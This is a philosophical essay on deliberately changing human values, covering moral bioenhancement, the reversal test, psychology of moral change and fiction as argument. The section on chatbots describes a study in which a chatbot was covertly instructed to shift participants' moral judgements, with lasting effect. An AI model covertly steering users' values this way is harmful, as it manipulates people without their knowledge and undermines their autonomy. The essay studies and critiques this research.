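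Parents face a small version of this problem. A couple who refuse to teach their daughter anything about kindness leave the job to her classmates and to advertisers. They can't avoid influencing her, but they can raise her to be kind and still leave her able to reconsider.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested applying this to whole generations. Each could revoke the choices of the one before, as long as it left the next generation free to do the same. That would prevent a dictator from filling the future with loyal copies of himself. But it would also make one value, openness to revision, permanent, so it isn't neutral. And it would stop a generation that had abolished slavery from making abolition irreversible. Carlsmith himself advises humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its future.

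### Making people better with drugs or genes

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that humanity may not survive long enough to become wise in the usual way. They advocate moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical methods to make people more moral. Their critic John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

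1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress makes it possible for ever smaller groups to harm millions of people, for instance with biological weapons. Drugs that improved people's thinking would speed this up.
3. In a population as large as humanity's, a few people will want to do so.
4. Nobody can yet make people moral enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
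5. Until somebody can, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

They conclude that if safe and effective moral enhancements ever exist, there are strong reasons to make them compulsory.

Harris thinks the first step is plainly false. Persson and Savulescu mention the gunman who killed 32 people within a few minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and say it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that anyone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may do so. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. These are fair counterexamples, but Persson and Savulescu hardly need the first step, because if one person could release a virus that killed millions, the chance that somebody else might prevent it in time would be little comfort.

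A bigger problem is how effective the treatment would have to be. Suppose one person in ten million would release such a virus if they could. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. Even if everyone took the treatment and it worked 99 per cent of the time, eight of them would remain, and one might be enough. A voluntary programme would probably do much worse, because the 800 are unlikely to volunteer. The argument from catastrophe therefore supports only a treatment that nearly everyone takes and that almost never fails.

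Harris objects that such a treatment would take away people's freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, people are free because they can know what is good and still choose whether to do it. If they could not do wrong, doing right would not be a choice, and there would be no virtue in it.

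Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that moral enhancement does not reduce freedom on either of the main views of freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that made them do what they think good more often would leave them as free as a morally perfect person is now. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, their freedom would limit how well any treatment could work.

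But if freedom does limit the treatment, some people will still be able to release the virus, and the treatment will not solve the problem meant to justify it. The other reply works best for people who already have good values but fail to act on them. A father who hates losing his temper with his children might take a drug to control it, and it would be odd to say that this made him less free. A drug that changed what he thought was good would need a different defence, because he might have been doing what he thought was good both before and after taking it.

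Thomas Douglas, another defender of moral enhancement, makes a similar reply in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Even if people are already capable of being moral, as Harris says, temptation often gets in the way. Harris admits this. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of the evidence, predicts that real treatments would shift people's tendencies in some moral decisions and not others, leaving them free to do wrong. This makes Harris's fear less pressing, but a modest shift in tendencies would do little to stop the last eight people from releasing the virus.

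Harris has a more practical worry about how precisely emotions can be targeted. Douglas suggested weakening emotions such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups. Harris thinks racism usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and that education, public disapproval and legislation have already reduced it dramatically. He also thinks some strong aversions are part of morality. A drug that dulled racial hostility might also dull the aversion people rightly feel towards someone who tortures those they love. He would welcome a drug that removed only the bad aversions, but he doubts anyone will ever make one.

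### Compulsory and secret treatment

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue that people would keep a great deal of freedom, and that protecting victims would justify taking away the rest. Societies already imprison dangerous people for much the same reason.

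But a would-be murderer might still hate his victims as much as ever and only be unable to harm them. According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, an intervention that restricts only what people can do may not count as moral enhancement, because Douglas defines enhancement as giving people better motives. William Simkulet, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, uses the term "moral compulsion" for forcing people to do what a virtuous person would do freely. For anyone who objects to having their values rewritten, it is an advantage that the machine leaves motives alone. If the machine worked, protecting victims would be no reason to also give the man a drug that removed his hatred.

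Changing a person's values may sometimes be the only way to protect someone else. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. A bystander has no bullets, only a dart containing a drug that would make the Nazi permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire the dart, and should choose it over a bullet if both are available. Firing it is justified because the Nazi is attacking the children, not because his values differ from the bystander's. The same justification would not apply to firing the dart at a neighbour who only stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden.

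Compulsory moral enhancement would mean treating everyone in order to reach a few dangerous people. Vaccination laws also burden many people who would never have infected anybody. But a vaccinated person can still decide that the law was a mistake, whereas moral enhancement might change the judgement she would use to decide that.

Someone who accepted compulsion might prefer to keep it secret, perhaps by adding the drug to the water supply, so that nobody would resist or feel humiliated by forced treatment. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people care about how they come to want things as well as what they want. They cite the view that hidden influences violate autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences they do. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to correct. If a drug meant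 to make people kind made them gullible instead, nobody outside the programme would know that the drug was the cause. The Superhappies at least told humans what they were planning, though they were powerful enough to do as they liked.

### Chatbots that shift moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether short conversations with an AI chatbot could change people's moral judgements. They recruited 54 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong, and excluded one whose data were incomplete. The participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

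Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to change the participant's ratings. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated a scenario above five, and for strictness if the rating was below five. Participants discussed another four scenarios with a chatbot that kept to topics unrelated to morality. They rated everything again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later. The table gives their average ratings, where a higher number means more immoral.

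| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion had a statistically significant effect that lasted two weeks. The researchers say the effect grew stronger over that time, but the differences between the two later sets of ratings were not significant. They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them.

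Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. This could also explain part of the result, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A participant who became more forgiving of the manager might have thought of an excuse for him while caring about fairness as much as ever. The conversations had only weak and inconsistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the offenders, which suggests a fairly shallow change.

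The new ratings might have been better, since the participants may have been too harsh about some acts and too relaxed about others. But the researchers did not choose which way to argue for that reason. Two people who rated the same act at 3 and 7 would have heard opposite arguments, whichever rating was nearer the truth. This is close to what Lewis meant by conditioning, because nobody had to believe the view the chatbot was defending. Unlike someone who swallows a drug, though, the participants heard reasons and could reject them.

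### Telling moral learning from distortion

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations, and checked the method against human ratings.

Among other things, they looked for users handing their moral judgements over to the chatbot. In severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or what to do about a partner, and accepted verdicts such as "toxic" or "manipulative" with little argument. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were this severe. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of this pattern got a thumbs-up more often than average.

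The researchers set a stricter test for actual distortion, because a person can ask for a verdict without their values changing for the worse. The user had to adopt a moral view because of the chatbot and then, in the same conversation, express regret or discomfort about its influence. If the user thought the new view over and felt it truly represented their values, the researchers counted this as genuine moral learning. They found no cases of distorted values in the 1.5 million conversations, but they found users adopting false beliefs in 0.048 per cent and regretting actions taken under the chatbot's influence in 0.018 per cent.

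This is an endorsement test, so it can't detect a change thorough enough to win the person's approval. Mele's Beth, who was delighted with the values her dean had secretly given her, would count as having learned something. The researchers acknowledge that people may not realise for years that they have lost themselves, and say that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

The researchers' results on false beliefs suggest how much the test might miss. They could count a belief as distorted because it was false, whether or not the user regretted it. Most users who had adopted such beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, went on believing them, so a test that required regret would have missed most of these cases. The researchers had no similar way to identify a false value, because they think values are personal and people must discover their own.

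The test can also count an improvement as a distortion. A man who has cut off his daughter for marrying outside their faith might decide, after a long exchange with a chatbot, that this was cruel. An hour later he might return, furious that it talked him into going soft. He would meet both conditions for distortion, although many people would say his brief change of mind was an improvement. The researchers' instructions also treat "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion. But a reader who turned against slavery because of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* might well have said the book convinced her.

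Teng and colleagues measured how far people's judgements moved, and Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people objected to such a change. Neither group measured whether the new judgements were better. Researchers could interview the father again a year later, along with his daughter, to learn how each had fared, but they would still need a moral view of their own to call his change of heart an improvement.

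## How far intuitions about changed values can be trusted

Anyone who calls the father's change of heart an improvement is probably relying partly on an intuition, a judgement about a case that comes before any argument for it. Every view about changed values depends on such judgements somewhere. Most people feel at once that Gandhi should refuse the pill and that the dean wronged Beth, and philosophers treat these reactions as evidence. But a reaction may have a cause unrelated to whether the change is good, such as a dislike of change itself.

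### Preferring things as they are

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's service.

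The reversal test is a way to check whether a moral judgement has the same fault. Bostrom and Ord apply it to people who think that a safe way of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good:

1. Take a change in some quantity that people think would make things worse overall, such as an increase in intelligence.
2. Ask them about the opposite change. Would it be better if everyone became slightly less intelligent?
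3. If they reject that too, they are treating the present level as a local optimum, which means that a small move in either direction would make things worse.
4. Ask them why the present level should be an optimum. If they have no good answer, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

A quantity like intelligence could have a great many values, and only a few of them can be local optima. It would be a coincidence if humans were at one, so people who believe we are need to explain why, and they may be able to. Bostrom and Ord agree that making everyone four inches taller would probably be pointless, since people have built doors and cars for the present range of heights. Some people also pass the test because they would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he seems to think that parents already have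 too much influence over them.

### Turning pain down, or up

Suppose the Superhappies offered only to make all human pain a tenth milder. Someone who thinks this would be bad for humanity should consider whether making it a tenth stronger would be good. Hardly anyone would welcome that, so the objector has to explain why humans already feel about the right amount of pain.

Evolution offers the most promising explanation of why the present amount of pain might be best. Pain makes people pull their hands out of fires, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. But Bostrom and Ord point out that natural selection favours whatever helps creatures leave descendants, which may not make their lives go well, and that it shaped humans in surroundings very different from today's. A ten-year-old who has broken her finger and is already with a doctor doesn't need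 hours of pain to tell her something is wrong. So evolution gives us a good reason to think that no pain would be too little, but a much weaker reason to think that the present amount is best.

Bostrom and Ord discuss three other replies. The first is that the change would bring difficulties. People who felt less pain would have to learn to check themselves for injuries more often, but they would need to learn this only once, and the benefit would last. The second is that the change might go wrong, for example if removing pain also weakened guilt and made people more aggressive. Bostrom and Ord answer that the results might also be unexpectedly good, so uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. The third is that the change might turn people into somebody else, but reducing pain by a tenth seems unlikely to do that.

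The double reversal test is a stronger version of the reversal test. Applied to pain, it would go like this. Suppose the present intensity of pain is 100, and a pollutant in the water raises it to 120. Nobody can remove the pollutant, so doctors give everyone a permanent treatment that lowers pain by 20, back to 100. Most people would approve. Many years later the pollutant is about to disappear, and pain will fall to 80 unless somebody intervenes. If people find it absurd to put the pollutant back, they apparently think that 80 is better than 100. They then need a reason to refuse the same treatment today, when the water is clean. They can't easily appeal to risk or to the difficulty of adjusting, because they would have considered both when they decided to let pain fall.

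We can repeat the story to lower pain to 60 and then to 40, but at some point people would start burning themselves without noticing, and they would be right to want the pollutant back. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test therefore supports making pain milder, but it doesn't show that the Superhappies should abolish pain. It also can't help us judge their plan for eating infants, because humans already eat none, so the number can't be lowered.

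Grief is harder to treat as a quantity. Someone might object that half as much grief for a dead child would be too little and twice as much too much, because grief ought to match what the parent has lost. A Superhappy could fairly ask why evolution should have produced exactly the right match, but the objector has at least given a reason that doesn't depend on how much people grieve now.

### When attachment is a good reason

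In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, some students received a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent turned down a swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that students may have become fond of what they had, and that this need not be irrational. But they think that someone judging what would be good for everyone has to do more than report their own preferences. People's distress at a change is one of its effects, and we should weigh it along with the others.

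Cohen would say that this misses the point, because the fact that a valuable thing already exists is itself a reason to keep it. Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) argues that such a reason can make preferring the status quo fully rational. A conservative of this kind can admit that a world with less heartbreak might contain more good overall. They don't claim that the present amount of heartbreak is optimal, so they don't have to explain why it would happen to be. Clarke's *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) also argues that people can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think.

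How well this defence works depends on what people are attached to. The customers with unreliable electricity presumably didn't cherish their power cuts, so attachment is a poor explanation of their choice. People don't seem to cherish the pain of a broken finger either. If they valued the present amount of it, they would want the pollutant back in the water. Heartbreak is more like an old wedding dress, because people connect it with someone they loved, so Akon would have a better case for keeping heartbreak than toothache.

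### Decline, agreement and one's own future

Intuitions about changed values also draw on beliefs about how people have changed and will change, and psychologists have found systematic errors in these beliefs. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert combined their own studies with decades of existing surveys, for a total of more than 12 million responses. People in at least 60 countries thought morality was declining. In American surveys from 1949 to 2019, with about 220,000 respondents, a majority saw a decline on 84 per cent of the questions. But people's answers about the present, such as whether they had been treated with respect the day before, hardly changed over the years.

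Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive moral decline because they hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present, while bad memories lose their force faster than good ones. As this explanation would predict, participants perceived less decline, no decline or even improvement when asked about people they knew well or about the years before their own birth.

This weakens any claim that values have got worse if the claim rests only on a feeling that people used to be better. The Confessor's generation nearly overthrew a government partly because of such a feeling. However, the surveys mostly concerned everyday decency, and people can stay polite while their views on slavery or animals change. Respondents' standards may also have changed. If people gradually came to expect less respect, they might have kept saying that others respected them even if they were getting less of it.

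A second error is to expect that others will come round to our own opinions in the future. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton reported this expectation in *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), based on six studies covering political views, scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment. Supporters and opponents of Donald Trump both tended to think that future opinion would move their way, and they can't both be right. The effect was strongest when people saw their view as objective. In a field experiment on political donations with about 660,000 people, the researchers also found that the belief can affect what people do now.

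Our intuitions are least reliable when they tell us that everyone would agree after enough reflection. Parfit expected people to agree in ideal conditions, and anyone who uses idealised endorsement has to predict what others would think if they knew more. When we imagine a slaveholder reflecting carefully, we probably picture him coming to agree with us. He might, but our confidence that he would is poor evidence. Huemer's argument is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies mainly on changes that have already happened.

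People also seem to underestimate how much they themselves will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. In a smaller study, some participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform now.

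People may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their predictions of future change could be right. The researchers compared their results with a separate study that had measured the personalities of a group of Americans twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that people had predicted too little change. That comparison did not cover values. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura later found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people, so the size of the gap may depend on culture.

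If the finding does hold for values, it gives people less reason to be confident that their present values are final and can safely be made permanent. It also makes their approval of a change beforehand less reliable, since they are judging a future life by values that may not last even if they reject the change. It doesn't show that their later values will be better. Someone who expects to change more than they had thought might reasonably take more care to protect an ideal.

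### Whether a story is a fair argument

Many of the cases in this debate are fiction, and a skilful writer can deliberately produce an intuition. Responding to Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, Robin Hanson complained that because people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, the order in which they meet moral dilemmas can affect what they end up believing, especially if the writer is good. He expected that Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers to his own views, and asked why those views should be better than any other novelist's. Hanson would rather read philosophers, whose explicit arguments leave less room for what he called "sneaky persuasion".

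Yudkowsky replied that he had published his explicit arguments before the story and had made the Superhappies' case as attractive as he could. He thinks fiction can give readers something like an experience, which a list of propositions can't. He also argues that abstract argument is easier to abuse. Anyone can write that slavery is good for the slave, but it is much harder to write a believable story that shows this, because readers notice when characters don't behave as real people would.

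In *Overcoming Fiction*, Hanson lists some of the tricks storytellers use to mislead readers, including making characters beautiful and witty and choosing which consequences to emphasise. He argues in *Biases Of Fiction* that fictional people have simpler motives than real ones, and that stories tend to affirm standard moral norms. Readers may not be able to guard against this by deciding to treat a story as mere entertainment. The blog post *Truth from fiction* (2010) suggests that memories of stories get mixed up with memories of real events and shape people's sense of how the world works.

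One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed a trick of this kind in *Three Worlds Collide*. The Superhappies' argument was as strong as it could be, but the ending in which humans accept their offer was a short, dull account of everyone's horror, while the other ending was longer and full of clever ideas. Another reader objected that a novel about a girl who dies in a sweatshop could be as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, although the case for banning sweatshops is much less clear. The girl's suffering would be a reason against sweatshops, but the novel would probably leave out what the other workers would do if the factory closed.

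Yudkowsky concedes part of this. A writer has to choose one specific future for a story, so the story can't convey how uncertain the writer is, and readers may remember the events as though they had seen them happen. Hanson's complaint also applies more widely than he allows. Parfit's addictive injection and Mele's brainwashers are very short stories, chosen to produce a particular reaction. Philosophers usually say what they think follows from a case, which makes it easier to disagree. But such short stories can also leave out details that would have changed a reader's mind.

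### Margaret's insect genes

Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. *Cracks in the glass*, an essay on fiction and moral learning, begins with someone who hopes to become a champion skier by watching champions. The champions go too fast to follow, and a beginner doesn't know what to look for, so it helps if an expert points out the technique. A philosopher can do something similar with a story by picking out the judgement that readers make and stating what it is supposed to support.

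Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, uses a short story by Eileen Gunn, "Stable Strategies for Middle Management". Margaret wants to be the boss, so she takes an insect-based genetic treatment to make her fit for management. It gives her compound eyes and a tongue like a stiletto. She becomes less patient and loses interest in sex and television. By the end she has bitten off her manager's head, which she considers a useful career move, and she feels she knows where she fits in.

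Stoner expects readers to agree that Margaret has probably made her own life worse, though the treatment did exactly what she wanted. He thinks so because her wish to be in charge doesn't suit her and success makes it harder for her to outgrow it. He argues that nearly everyone is in the same position because people's values keep developing, citing Quoidbach and his colleagues. At sixteen, Stoner would gladly have changed his body and dulled his other interests to become a better footballer. He gave up serious football before he was eighteen and is relieved that he never had the chance to make those changes. He concludes that radical enhancements, which would remove or greatly weaken human biological limits, would probably be a mistake for the rest of us too.

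He defends the method by comparing it with medical ethics, where people often reason from detailed real cases. Nobody has real cases from the future, so he thinks good speculative fiction is the best substitute. A one-paragraph example about an ambitious office worker would probably not show readers what is wrong with Margaret's choice. He adds that philosophers should use such stories to examine values and should not try to write rules for imaginary technologies.

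This answers much of Hanson's objection, because Stoner states his premises and anyone can reject them. The doubtful premise is that we are not meaningfully different from Margaret. Gunn made her ambition a bad fit for her and chose a treatment that makes it permanent. But someone who took a drug to live for a thousand years could change careers many times. Stoner replies that people may need to outgrow even a wish for eternal youth, but this is much less obvious than his verdict on Margaret, and the story does little to support it.

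Stoner also warns that philosophers who write stories to make a point risk producing "message fiction". Gunn didn't write her story to support Stoner's argument, which is a reason to trust it a little more than *Three Worlds Collide*, where Yudkowsky was illustrating his own theory. But Stoner still chose Gunn's story, and he might have chosen one with a happier ending.

### Three ways to make people content

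One of Hanson's remedies for the influence of fiction is to read alternative versions of the same story. Three works come close to being such versions, because each describes people who have become content with a way of life that many readers would refuse.

| Story | Values before the change | Did people agree? | How fast it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | None, since conditioning starts before birth | No | Throughout childhood |
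| *The Gentle Romance* | An ordinary adult's | Yes, to each step | Over decades |
| *Pluribus* | Ordinary adults' | No | Almost at once |

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in bottles and stunts those meant for menial work by depriving them of oxygen. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers, and recordings played during sleep teach older children to love their place in society. Adults take a drug when anything upsets them. John, who grew up outside this system, says that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy".

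Most of these people never had other values for the state to override, so overriding values can't be what is wrong with their upbringing. To find out what is, we could imagine the same society without the stunted workers. A reader who would accept that society was objecting to the harm done to the workers. A reader who still found it horrible might object to planners choosing people's values for the sake of stability, or might think that a life without books and strong attachments is a poor one, however people came to want it.

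Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) tells almost the opposite story. A lonely man reluctantly turns on the AI assistant in his glasses. It helps him make friends, and later systems predict his thoughts and then read them from his brain. He marries, and he and his wife give up their bodies, merge their minds and eventually join a group mind. At the start he expects his distant successors to be disgusted by people like him, but the assistant predicts that he will look back on himself with love, and he does.

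No one forces the man, and billions of other people choose to keep their bodies or remain individuals. Near the end, the group mind separates for a while so that each member can decide alone whether to join a voyage to the stars. He finds being alone strange and lonely, and his choice is obvious to him. This separation looks like the power to change course that Ammann thinks makes a change legitimate. But by then he has spent decades in the group, and a program that predicted his later thoughts has advised him along the way. He accepted every step, but when he first got the new glasses, nobody showed him the final result and asked whether he wanted it.

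In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025), scientists build a virus from instructions in a signal from space. It joins nearly everyone on Earth into a single contented mind. Carol, a novelist, is one of the few people it doesn't affect. The joined people are kind to her and eager to please, but they want her to become one of them.

*Pluribus* and *The Gentle Romance* both depict contented people who share their thoughts, so a reader who is horrified only by *Pluribus* is probably objecting to how they came to do so. Lack of consent is one difference, but the virus in *Pluribus* also acts suddenly, and many people die when it spreads, including Carol's partner. To remove those other differences, we could imagine a harmless virus that joins people's minds over thirty years without their noticing. If that still seems much worse than what happens to the couple in *The Gentle Romance*,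 consent matters to us apart from speed and deaths. If both stories disturb us, we may be objecting to the loss of separate minds, and consent would not remove that objection.

We can also apply a reversal test to Carol, who looks for a way to undo the joining. The joined people are content and don't want her to succeed. If it was wrong to join them without their consent, it may also be wrong to separate them without it. A viewer who still wants her to succeed could say that she would give back what the virus took from them. The viewer can test this view by asking whether they would still want her to separate people who had always shared one mind, using a virus she had invented.
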